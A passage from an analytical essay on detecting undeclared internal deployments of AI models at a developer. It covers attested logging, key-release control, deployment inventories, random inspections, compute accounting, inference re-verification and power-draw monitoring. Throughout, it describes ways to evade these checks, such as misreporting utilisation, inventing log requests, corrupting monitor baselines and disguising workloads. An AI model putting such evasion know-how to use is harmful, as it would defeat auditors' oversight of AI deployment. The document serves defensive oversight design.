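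The software must also record what it loads. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general program that can run many models, so an attestation of the program does not identify the model. The log entry needs the hashes of the weights, any adapter and the system prompt. Otherwise, a server could run an unregistered variant on approved software.

Someone also has to confirm that the approved program matches its published source code. If the executive's own engineers compile it, they could add an exception for certain users. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a reproducible build, in which several parties separately compile the source code and check that they get identical programs. The key service should also stop accepting old versions with known flaws, or someone could run one instead.

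The key service would keep its own log of every key it released. If the 62 copies of the hidden model each loaded the weights separately, the log would contain at least 62 entries for them. A person could read that many entries, but not the millions of requests the copies might handle. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs to load the model, which would make an unexpected release easier to notice.

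### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already runs a large service with many of these features. Its *Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts each request so only certain servers can read it. The request then passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address, and a load balancer, which helps choose the servers but can't read the request.

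The phone accepts only servers whose attested software matches an entry in a public, append-only log. Apple also promised to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant updates came out earlier, so that researchers could inspect it. The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general logging system. They can send out information only in formats that Apple has specified and audited in advance.

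Apple designed these restrictions to stop its servers from keeping users' data. The same method could force a server to keep a record, because in both cases the hardware proves that the server is running software with a known logging policy. But in Apple's system, the user's phone blocks unapproved servers, and Apple's users want that protection. An executive's helpers would use a device that didn't check. An internal version therefore has to put the block in the key service, where a user who wants to avoid logging can't switch it off.

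In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's chips, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved. An AI developer could keep a similar ledger of every machine that may receive a key. The extension suggests that a company no longer needs to make its own chips to offer attested serving, although Apple planned to add the full set of protections gradually over the summer.

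AI developers are adopting the technology too. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a service meant to prevent everyone involved in running it, including Cohere, from reading customers' prompts and responses. A LessWrong post, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027.

These products could make a transparency rule cheaper to implement, since companies would already have the hardware and the key service. They could also help an executive hide a project. A protected environment hides its contents from the company's own administrators, so if its software keeps no log, the security team would learn even less about the project than it would on ordinary machines. A rule that required confidential computing without specifying what the software must record could therefore make concealment easier.

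### Who controls the keys

An executive who controls the key service can get the model's weights without attacking the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the policy on who receives keys can in effect decrypt the weights by adding themselves as a recipient. NVIDIA likewise says its design does not protect against a compromised key administrator. At most companies, the key administrator ultimately reports to the chief executive.

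Forethought recommends security that is "robust against senior executives". For the key service, this would mean that no single person can change the release policy, and that at least one of the people who must approve a change is someone the executive can't dismiss. The service should also record every change in the tamper-evident log before the change takes effect, so that an executive who persuaded everyone to approve an exception would still leave evidence of it.

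The security of the key service also depends on where it runs. A cloud provider's key service is convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that someone with the developer's administrator account could change its policy with a simple edit. The developer could build its own service, although that is hard to do securely. It could also run the service inside a protected environment that the key never leaves. The administrator then couldn't read the key, but whoever approves the service's software would still decide when the service releases one.

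NVIDIA has one group release keys and another run the machines, and the second group never holds keys. The executive would then have to win over two departments. This separation offers less protection if both report to the same person.

Emergencies will create pressure to allow an override. If the key service failed, a company with 100,000 accelerators could lose $200,000 of computing power an hour, at $2 per accelerator-hour. A second key service under the same rules would be safer than an emergency password. If the company insists on a password, using it should trigger an alert to people outside the executive's control.

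### Recording use without reading it

Most of the thousands of entries a day would record requests from honest employees, and some would be private. Someone might ask an internal model about an illness or how to report a manager. An executive who could search those requests could easily use the log to find a potential whistleblower. Gloria Z counts the loss of personal privacy in the name of AI governance among the worst possible failures.

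A log can provide most of the evidence needed to enforce a transparency rule without recording the content of conversations. Each entry could record the time, the project, the hashes of the model and its instructions, the accelerator time, and a code in place of the user's name. At 500 bytes per entry, a billion entries would take up only 500 gigabytes. If a team of ten used a helpful-only model for 360,000 accelerator-hours in a month, the log would show it without revealing what they asked the model. Apple's restriction on what may leave a server is a useful precedent, because software that can send out only fixed fields can't quietly start collecting conversations.

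The log can also hold a hash of each conversation, so that investigators who later obtained the transcript could check that nobody had edited it. The software should add a long random number to the conversation before hashing it and store that number with the transcript. Without it, someone could hash a list of likely questions and see which ones matched.

The company could keep the transcripts themselves encrypted for a limited time and require two people from different departments to open one. An independent lawyer could first review any that contained legal advice. Keeping no transcripts would protect privacy better, but investigators who found a suspicious project would have to rely on the helpers' account of it.

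Even records without content can reveal things an employee may not want colleagues to know, such as using a model at three in the morning or not using it for six weeks. Staff could see only the totals for each project, while a reviewer outside the executive's control could see individual entries when there was a specific reason. The system should also log the reviewer's searches.

Privacy rules often hide totals for small groups, because readers might work out who did what. Here that would also hide the shadow team, so the company should hide the users' identities but still show the project.

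### Hardware attacks, costs and earlier copies

An executive may have unlimited access to the building, which most hackers lack. NVIDIA says confidential computing doesn't protect against physical attacks or side channels, which are clues such as timing that can reveal secret data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that someone who stole the private keys used to sign attestations could forge attestations. A forged attestation would make a server without logging look like an approved one. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with this approach is that hardware is hard to audit.

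Apple takes high-resolution images of its servers' components before sealing the servers, and an outside observer monitors the checks when they reach the data centre. On Google's machines, attestations for the most sensitive components rely on at least two independent vendors, so compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not be enough (InfoQ, 2026). These measures would make an attack more expensive and probably require the executive to recruit specialists. But one successful attack could be enough, because nobody can recall a copy of the weights once it has left the protected environment.

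The protection may also slow the models down. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't say by how much, and the slowdown would depend on the model and hardware. For the imaginary company, each 1% of lost capacity would be 720,000 accelerator-hours a month, worth $1.44 million, which is twice what the hidden project uses. A company might therefore limit the system to its most capable models and to helpful-only variants. Gloria Z notes that a zero-knowledge proof, the purely mathematical alternative, can guarantee that a particular model produced an answer but slows inference by several orders of magnitude.

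Copies made before the weights were encrypted are harder to deal with. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design normally begins after training, when readable weights may already be in storage. They suggest either destroying those copies as soon as the encrypted version is ready or doing the last stages of training inside a protected environment. They also note that an insecure backup could defeat the whole system.

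Both options would be hard to use at a company whose researchers save 2.5 million variants a year and need to open many of them. Machines that train models can also run them, so the helpers could run a readable variant on the research cluster without asking for a key. Extending encryption to the cluster would prevent this but would disrupt much more of the company's ordinary work.

Models that existed before the company introduced the system are also outside it. Their value will fall as better ones replace them, but last year's helpful-only model might still be good enough to plan a political campaign. Someone could run a readable copy of it on separate machines without needing a key or producing a log entry, so an auditor would have to find it from evidence outside the logs.

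## Testing whether a deployment inventory is complete

An auditor looking for a hidden model would probably start with the deployment inventory. Every entry may be accurate, but the inventory is incomplete because it omits the hidden model. An executive who wants to hide one project has good reason to keep the rest of the inventory in excellent order.

### What an entry should contain

An inspector can test an inventory for either property only if its entries are specific enough to compare with a running machine. An entry that reads "internal research" would match almost anything. The table shows the fields a useful entry needs, filled in as if the executive had honestly declared the hidden project.

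| Field | Honest entry for the hidden project |
|---|---|
| Owner | The executive, by name |
| Model | Fingerprints of the weights and any adapter, and the parent model |
| Purpose | Planning a private political campaign |
| Instructions | The full system prompt and its earlier versions |
| Users | Ten people, and who gave each of them access |
| Connections | The tools, data and other models it can use |
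| Computing power | 500 accelerators, 360,000 accelerator-hours a month |
| Location | The data centre, and the company that runs the machines |
| Exemptions | Any monitoring that is off, who approved this and until when |
| Dates | First use, latest change and next review |

No executive would file that entry, but the fields make a false entry harder to write. For example, if the stated purpose were "testing the company's defences", a colleague could ask why none of the ten users worked in security.

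A rule also has to define what counts as a single deployment. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems can be so closely connected that it is hard to say where one ends. A workable unit is one model with one set of instructions and one purpose. If any of these changes, the owner has to file a new entry.

The first use beyond testing should trigger an entry, as with a newly saved variant, even if nobody has formally approved a project. The owner should update the entry when new people or tools gain access, when the work moves to other machines or another company, or when it uses more computing power than stated. Software could create a bare entry as soon as a job starts, and the owner could have three days to add the purpose. The California and New York laws don't define such triggers between regular reports.

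The disclosure table that Charnock and colleagues propose is much less specific. They ask what kinds of tasks a developer gives its internal models (such as coding or generating training data), how long the models work without human steering, and roughly how many employees have access. A company could answer every question truthfully without identifying a single deployment. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how many deployments were active and how long each had been running, but gave these questions lower priority. Their proposal also applies only to models whose work shapes the developer's own AI research or infrastructure, so a model that plans a political campaign might not be covered.

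These choices suit their purpose of helping outsiders judge a company's overall risk without burdening the company too much. But an inspector can't use broad categories to find a hidden project. If she found an unfamiliar model writing software on 500 accelerators, the company could say it had already disclosed "coding".

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. They warn that changes may be frequent enough to tempt developers to rush their reports. If the executive's project went unreported for 90 days, it could use more than a million accelerator-hours. Staff therefore need a list that the company updates continuously and can use to prepare its quarterly reports. Keeping the list current may not add much work, since Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of their own proposal to come from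 setup, including "constructing and reconciling an inventory".

### Why checking the entries is not enough

Suppose the imaginary company's inventory has 400 entries. An inspector interviews every owner, reads every system prompt, compares every fingerprint with the model in use, and finds that all 400 entries are correct. She has still learned nothing about the hidden project, because she checked only the deployments listed in the inventory.

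Outside evaluators can have the same problem. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. Evaluators can use that kind of access to check whether a company has described a model accurately, but not to confirm that it gave them access to every model.

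Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports are hard to verify, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false report leaves a written record that regulators can use later. This is plausible for a company as a whole, but less convincing for an executive whose plan depends on secrecy.

Financial auditors deal with this by checking in both directions. An auditor can pick an entry in the accounts and look for the invoice behind it, which tests whether the entry is real. She can also pick an invoice and look for its entry, which tests whether anything is missing from the accounts. Auditors usually call the first check vouching and the second tracing.

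Tracing matters most for debts, because a company that wants to look healthy is more likely to omit a debt than to invent one. In a search for unrecorded liabilities, the auditor goes through payments made in the weeks after the financial year ends and checks which ones settled bills from the old year. If the company paid a data centre $720,000 in January for December's work, and its December accounts show no such debt, she has found an omission that the accounts alone would not have revealed.

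An inspector can search for unlisted deployments in the same way. She can start with a new copy of the weights, an exemption from monitoring, a grant of access, an unexplained bill or a machine, and ask which inventory entry accounts for it.

### How many machines to inspect

In the imaginary company, 500 of the 100,000 accelerators, or 0.5%, run undeclared work. The inspector picks a running accelerator at random, identifies the model on it and looks for the matching entry. She has a 99.5% chance of missing the hidden project on any one check. The chance that she finds it at least once in n checks is:

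1 − 0.995^n

Her chance of finding the project is 39% with 100 checks, 78% with 300, and 95% with 600. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the hidden share, so a project half the size would need about 1,200. If she drew the 600 checks from the inventory instead, she would have no chance of finding the project, because it isn't listed there.

She can spread the checks out. At 20 a day, she would complete 600 in a month and have an even chance of finding the project within the first week.

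The calculation holds only if she chooses at random from a full list of the company's machines. If the 500 accelerators are in a rented building that isn't on the list, no number of checks will find them. The list should therefore come from purchase and delivery records, not from the manager of the data centre. She also has to spread her checks across servers. If each server holds eight accelerators and she saves time by checking all eight, 600 accelerators amount to only 75 separate checks, because accelerators in the same server will usually be running the same model. Her chance of finding the project then falls to 31%.

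The helpers must also have no warning of a check. With an hour's notice, they could stop the hidden model or load a registered one. If they run the hidden model only at night, an inspector who works office hours will never see it. If it runs half the time and she checks at random hours, she needs about 1,200 checks.

Finally, she has to be able to match a job to its entry. She should take the fingerprint from the machine itself, since anyone can give a job a misleading label. Careless records will still cause false alarms. If 1% of honest jobs have no entry, 600 checks will turn up about six of them, along with about three accelerators from the hidden project. Someone must investigate all nine, and the executive's best excuse will be that the hidden project was also left out by mistake.

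### What auditors found in government inventories

The US government's experience suggests that such oversights are common. A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to list their uses of AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has examined these lists several times.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 civilian agencies. Twenty of them listed about 1,200 current and planned uses in total, and three reported none. Only five agencies gave full information about every use they listed. Thirteen of the other 15 left out required details, such as a use's stage of development. Nine agencies included research projects that the instructions told them to omit, and four listed the same use more than once.

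GAO could find these faults by comparing the inventories with the instructions. But it could not tell from this comparison whether the five good inventories were complete, or whether the three agencies that reported no uses had none. At least one of those three was wrong. GAO reported in May 2026 that the Small Business Administration had adopted a machine-learning tool in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes. Officials said they had missed it because they hadn't asked about AI outside the chief information officer's office.

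The same agency compiled an internal list of 21 uses in 2024 but didn't publish an inventory until March 2026. Officials could not explain the delay because nobody had documented the decisions and the staff responsible had left. An investigator who asks an AI company about a missing entry could easily get the same answer, whether or not anyone had meant to hide something.

Agencies have been slow to correct the faults. GAO's page for the 2023 report lists all 15 of its recommendations on inventories as open. The page's latest updates are from 2024, so some agencies may have made the changes since. The Departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs sent newer inventories, but GAO found that gaps remained.

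A later audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), tested whether the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had left any AI out of its inventory. The inventory listed 126 active uses in June 2025, and GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries. GAO then looked for missing tools by reviewing other documents and interviewing officials. The IRS had omitted AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, and officials said they had not known that ID.me was using AI. The IRS had also omitted several tools that its criminal investigators used to gather online information.

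The investigators' explanation is more relevant here. They said the rules had been unclear, and that they might also have left tools out to avoid revealing information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested putting a high-level entry in the main inventory and keeping the details in a separate one, like a sealed entry for a restricted project.

The IRS was also often late in adding uses to its inventory. It had started 43 of them before August 2022 but did not list them until 2023 or later. In November 2022, it began work on a tool to identify possible insider threats, which it added in June 2025. IRS policy requires an entry once managers formally approve resources for a use. An executive could avoid this requirement by never asking for approval.

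A model already in the inventory can also be given a new purpose without a new entry. The IRS built a model to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to choose returns for enforcement. GAO thought each use needed its own entry, but IRS officials disagreed because the uses had similar goals. An AI company could make the same argument if an executive began using a model approved for security research against rivals, so the rule should require a new entry whenever the purpose changes.

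GAO also recommended that the IRS search its contracts for AI, because the agency had not examined thousands of contracting documents. Officials warned that keyword searches might miss some uses, because contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology. An executive's lease to a subsidiary could be just as vague, so the inspector should compare the contracts with what the machines are doing.

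These reports show that honest organisations leave things out of their inventories, and that auditors who read only the inventory can miss the omissions for years. None of the reports describes a deliberate attempt to hide a major project.

### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

Nuclear inspectors learned to look for deliberate omissions after the 1991 Gulf War. Before the war, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, including highly enriched uranium fuel for two reactors. Iraq also had a uranium enrichment programme that it had deliberately not declared.

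Those declarations did limit what Iraq could do with the reactor fuel. Iraqi officials later described a crash programme to recover enriched uranium from the fuel and turn it into metal by April 1991. The programme stopped when air raids began in January. The IAEA said the plan would have involved a "readily detectable violation" of Iraq's agreement. The separate enrichment programme used material and sites that inspectors weren't checking.

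The leads to that programme came from outside Iraq's declarations. According to the IAEA, the press had speculated about secret work for years, but national governments held what little additional information there was and passed edited versions to the inspectors. Overhead images led one team to an army barracks to look for enrichment equipment that Iraq had moved. Iraq obstructed the inspection, then disclosed its conversion and enrichment work in July 1991.

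Iraq also misdescribed a site that inspectors knew about. Until 21 October 1991, it said that Al Atheer was a materials production centre. It then admitted that the site also served its weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Iraq released much more information after Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel left the country in August 1995. Revealing what Iraq had hidden therefore took foreign intelligence, intrusive inspections and the departure of a senior insider.

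In the early 1990s, the IAEA's governing bodies concluded that the agency already had the right and the duty to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. But inspectors still needed better ways to do this. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from a US national laboratory, explains how events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol. This 1997 agreement gives inspectors more information and access to more places than earlier safeguards did.

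A country that implements both agreements can receive a "broader conclusion" from the IAEA. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* explains that this includes a finding that nothing indicates undeclared nuclear material or activities, and that 72 countries had received it at the end of 2020. The finding is worded this way because inspectors can't prove that nothing is missing, only that they looked where signs would probably appear and found none. An auditor of an AI company should make the same limited claim and state how many machines she checked.

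Iran began applying the protocol provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021. A search for undeclared activity is of little use if the inspected party can end it, so an AI company's executives should not be able to cancel the inspections.

An AI company is easier to search than a country because it is much smaller and its processors are mostly in a few large buildings. But uranium enrichment can leave physical traces that inspectors find long afterwards, while an accelerator looks the same an hour after a hidden model stops running. Inspectors therefore need to catch the model while it is running or find records of its use. They can also borrow another nuclear method, comparing the total amount of material with the amount that declared activities explain.

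### Refusing to run unlisted models

All of these inventories rely on people to declare models. An undeclared model still runs, and the executive faces no consequences until someone notices. A company could set its machines to refuse to run any model without a current inventory entry. If the service that releases keys to the weights enforced this rule, the executive's helpers couldn't simply switch it off.

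The executive would then have to file a false entry or find machines outside the system. Inspectors can catch a false entry by picking entries from the inventory and comparing them with the actual work. They can also check the other machines at random for unlisted models, and would have fewer machines to cover. Suppose the company applies the refusal to 60,000 accelerators but exempts 40,000 used by researchers, who constantly load experimental models. If the hidden project moves to the research machines, its 500 accelerators make up 1.25% of that group. About 240 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding it, compared with about 600 across the whole company.

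The drawback is that clerical errors would stop honest work. If an owner forgot to renew an entry, a model used for customer service could shut down when the entry expired. The company could allow emergency entries that take a minute to file, appear in the inventory at once and expire after a day. The company would have to limit the number of emergency entries for each model, or the executive could file a new one every day.

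The company would still need others to declare the models they run on machines it doesn't control. The IRS could not have made ID.me's servers refuse an unlisted model, but it could have required ID.me to disclose its use of AI. An AI developer would likewise depend on the reporting terms in its licences to subsidiaries and partners.

### Thieves, trade secrets and trivial entries

A full inventory would show a thief which models were worth stealing, who had access to them and where monitoring was off. Staff should therefore see fewer fields than inspectors do. They need to see each deployment's owner, purpose, team size and computing power, but not the building or the users' names. They could see that a monitoring exemption existed without learning exactly what it covered. Fingerprints can stay visible, because nobody can reconstruct a model from its fingerprint.

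Federal agencies already record some AI uses that they do not publish. In the inventories that GAO reviewed in 2023, agencies withheld 353 of their 1,241 uses from the public but reported them to the White House budget office.

Some risk would remain, since a spy could bribe one of the company's 5,000 employees. Recording who opened each entry would help catch the spy. But the executive could use those records to see which employees were curious about the hidden project, so only an independent reviewer should have access to them.

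Trade secrets are a harder problem because some of the most useful fields in the inventory are also the most sensitive. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries, which works well for the public. But a summary can't replace the inventory, because nobody can match it to a particular machine. An auditor could check the published summary against the full inventory. For staff, the company could seal a sensitive project's description for a few months, as in the register of restricted projects.

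The last objection is that staff would stop reading an inventory full of trivial entries. The federal inventories were cluttered too. Of the 1,241 uses in GAO's 2023 review, 277 were research projects that agencies shouldn't have listed. The rules also kept changing. Agencies had to list even the simplest regression models, a basic statistical tool, in 2023 but not in 2024.

A company could leave uses below 100 accelerator-hours a month out of the inventory. The executive would have to split the hidden project into more than 3,600 pieces to stay under that limit, and software could prevent this by adding up all use of the same model. The inventory should still list each team's remaining small uses as one total. Staff could then add those totals to the usage of the listed deployments and check whether the sum accounts for the company's overall accelerator use.

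## Comparing computing power used with uses declared

Staff who add up the inventory like this are doing compute accounting, which means comparing the accelerator-hours a company had with the hours its declared uses explain. The comparison could reveal a hidden deployment before anyone has found the model, the helpers or the machines, because the declared uses won't account for the hours the deployment takes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes compute accounting as a way for governments to check each other's AI projects, but an auditor inside a company can use it too. Ideally, according to the paper, declared uses would add up to 100% of the computing power used.

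### The compute balance

For any period, the balance is:

U = A − T − I − Z

Here A is the accelerator-hours available, T is declared training, I is declared inference, Z is idle time and U is unexplained use. If the inventory is complete and every measurement is perfect, U is zero. The auditor has to measure idle time herself, because executives could otherwise hide work most easily by reporting it as idle time.

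An honest company can also use this comparison to show that it never ran a forbidden job. It can't show this directly, but as Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, it can show that its verified jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres, which leaves no room for any others.

Nuclear inspectors have long used a similar balance, known as material accountancy. At a plant that processes uranium or plutonium, they add deliveries to the opening stock, then subtract shipments and the closing stock. The remainder is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely exactly zero, even when no one has taken anything, because scales are imperfect and some material sticks in the pipes. Inspectors compare it with the standard deviation of the measurement error, which describes how far the remainder typically strays from zero when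 nothing has been taken. If the standard deviation is 10 kilograms, they can't distinguish a theft of 5 kilograms from ordinary error.

Nuclear inspectors can check sealed fuel assemblies more easily than powders and liquids because they can count the assemblies. Similarly, an auditor at an AI company can count accelerators exactly but can only estimate how many hours a piece of work should have taken.

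### How much error the balance can tolerate

The hidden project uses 360,000 of the imaginary company's 72 million accelerator-hours a month, or 0.5%. The table shows how visible that gap is if the auditor investigates whenever U is more than two standard deviations above zero. With normally distributed errors, an honest company would trigger an investigation in about 2% of checks.

| Standard deviation of monthly error | Period | Gap in standard deviations | Chance of an investigation |
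|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One month | 0.5 | 7% |
| 0.1% | One month | 5 | 99.9% |
| 1%, random each month | Twelve months | 1.7 | 39% |
| 1%, the same every month | Twelve months | 0.5 | 7% |

Waiting helps the auditor only if the errors are random. Over a year, the hidden project uses 4.32 million hours. Random monthly errors partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of their total grows only by a factor of the square root of 12, from 720,000 hours to about 2.5 million. A systematic error, such as a formula that always overstates the hours needed for training, grows as fast as the gap, so even a small one limits how much waiting helps. If the monthly error had a random part of 1% and a systematic part of 0.3%, the gap would never exceed 1.7 standard deviations, however many years the auditor waited.

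She can do better by drawing up a separate balance for each cluster. Suppose there are ten clusters of 10,000 accelerators, each with an error of 1%. If all 500 hidden accelerators are in one cluster, they make up 5% of it, and the gap is five standard deviations. The executive could spread the project evenly across all ten clusters, which would bring the gap in each back to half a standard deviation. But the helpers would need machines in ten places, and more technicians might notice the project.

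An error of 0.1% is 72,000 hours a month, equivalent to losing track of 100 accelerators. A careful company could probably achieve that from its scheduler's records, which give the start and end of each job. An auditor who doesn't trust those records has to work out the hours from the work itself. In one of the methods that Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe, she would calculate:

hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

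Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the job achieves, and a small error in it can hide many hours of computing. Suppose the company declares a training run of 5.2 × 10^25 operations on accelerators with a peak of 10^15 operations a second. The run takes 36.1 million accelerator-hours at 40% utilisation and 35.2 million at 41%. An executive who reports 40% for a run that achieved 41% can therefore hide about 880,000 accelerator-hours of other work, more than twice what the hidden project needs.

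Baker, Kulp and colleagues recommend assuming a high utilisation, so that declared work explains as few hours as possible. The executive then gains less, but an honest company whose software runs slowly will appear to have hours missing. The number of operations can also be misleading, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of a declared run of 10^25 operations in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A discrepancy that large would hide a gap of 0.5%, so the auditor needs to know how the software ran as well as what it produced.

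### What 500 accelerators can run

The earlier estimate of 1,240 simultaneous tasks assumed that eight accelerators could handle twenty tasks. Counting operations gives another estimate of capacity, in tokens a second. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists the published peak of NVIDIA's A100, an older accelerator, as 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations per token. At their peak, 500 A100s could generate about 780,000 tokens a second.

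Real systems are far slower, because a chip generating text spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. At 10% of their peak, the chips generate 78,000 tokens a second, enough for 1,560 agents at 50 tokens a second each. At 3% of peak they could support about 470 agents, and at 30% about 4,700. The percentage of peak and the speed per agent are assumptions, and newer chips are faster, so the true number of agents could be several times higher or lower.

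It does suggest that an auditor shouldn't dismiss a small gap as harmless. Even the 100 accelerators that a 0.1% error could hide might run about 300 agents.

### Checking that declared inference took place

An executive could hide the gap by having the helpers add invented requests to the log of a registered model until its apparent use accounted for the missing 360,000 hours. To detect this, the auditor can pick requests from the log, rerun them on her own copy of the model and compare the answers with those in the log.

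The answers may differ even if the log is accurate. Chips round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition, which varies with what else the server is doing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next token, and produced 80 different texts.

Their method, Token-DiFR, separates harmless rounding from a real discrepancy. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a number that determines the whole random sequence, so an auditor who knows the seed can add exactly the same noise. She then calculates:

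d = z(her token) − z(recorded token)

where z is her model's score for a token plus the noise. If both tokens are the same, d is zero. Rounding usually produces small differences, while a different model or setting produces larger or more frequent ones. She averages d over many tokens and compares the result with that of honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and about a million output tokens for each configuration. More than 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. The method could almost perfectly detect a model with weights compressed to four bits each within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the auditor and the company used different chips, the method failed to reliably detect the two smallest changes to the largest model, but using the same chips solved this.

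These tests mostly covered compressed models and wrong settings. A small adapter that changes a model's loyalties might alter very few tokens in ordinary conversations, so the error rates may not carry over. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al., 2025) describes an earlier check, meant to detect hidden fine-tuning and undisclosed system prompts, that compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that such fingerprints show only that a text is consistent with the model's calculations, not that the model wrote it. The helpers could have the hidden model write an answer, then pass the text through the registered model to create matching fingerprints. Checking the tokens against the seed makes this much harder.

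One stricter approach is to predict a model's exact outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports doing this on four types of NVIDIA chip, provided the auditor knows certain details of how the software ran. If this works at scale, an executive could no longer blame a discrepancy on rounding. A second approach, zero-knowledge proofs, is still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model.

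The auditor can check a random sample of requests instead of all of them. If the company declares 36 million hours of inference and 360,000 of them (1%) are invented, she can pick 300 requests at random, weighted by the hours claimed for each, and have a 95% chance of including at least one false entry. She should also time each re-run on the same type of machine, because the helpers could otherwise log a genuine one-hour request as taking two.

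### Power and network traffic

An accelerator's power draw varies with its work, and an auditor can measure it with her own equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200. During training, the power draw dips recognisably when the software updates the model's weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead used nine readings that NVIDIA's chips already provide, such as temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Their method needs no added measuring equipment, but the company's own software collects the readings and could falsify them.

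In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson recorded only the declared work and had software flag anything that looked different. This suits a transparency rule well, because the auditor doesn't have to guess what an executive might be hiding. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tried to detect training from a single meter for a whole data centre. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which gives the power draw a rhythm.

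| Study | Test conditions | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200, 17 open models, 25 non-AI tasks | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and other work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine types of chip | 98% accuracy in identifying training | 43% detected |
| Kimpson | One H200, one very small model, 23 hours of recordings | At least 99.9% of five-second samples of training flagged | All 188 hidden episodes detected, but none adapted to the detector |
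| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data only | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, with 1% false alarms | As few as 27% detected in five minutes, but at least 87% over a day |

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%, and the best disguise in the simulated data centre required 93% to 267% more computing power to train an equally good model. These detection methods could therefore discourage an executive from secretly training a large model.

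However, the hidden project mostly runs inference. A helpful-only variant has the same structure as the public model and performs the same kinds of calculation, so its power draw would probably look almost identical. None of the four studies tested whether a detector could tell two such variants of a model apart.

False alarms are another obstacle. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on 100,000 accelerators would raise about 11,000 alarms an hour, although a single alarm gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which prompts questions but doesn't by itself prove a violation, and nobody could follow up on that many alarms with questions.

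An executive could also corrupt the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one type of hidden training. It also raised no extra alarms that would have suggested a problem. The auditor should therefore supervise the recordings, and later run some undeclared work herself to check that the monitor detects it.

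#### Estimating the amount of work from energy

Power readings can't identify hidden work, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that they give only a loose upper limit on how much there could be. On an A100 chip, the energy per operation varied by a factor of 13.5 depending on the number format and by almost two depending on the data. An operator can therefore run the declared work on data that needs little energy and use the energy saved for hidden work, leaving total energy use unchanged.

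In their demonstration, the hidden work reached 41% of the chip's capacity while the chip used as much energy as in an honest run. They calculated an upper limit on hidden work of 116% of capacity, which is above 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format than declared work. Re-running the declared work would lower the limit to 34%, but only if the auditor knew the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet verify independently. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power lowered the limit to 5.9%.

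The executive needs only 0.5% of the company's computing capacity. If the 5.9% limit applied to the whole company, almost twelve projects of that size would fit within it. But Kimpson and colleagues measured single chips and give no limit for a data centre, where an operator would have more ways to distribute the work.

#### Following the answers out of the building

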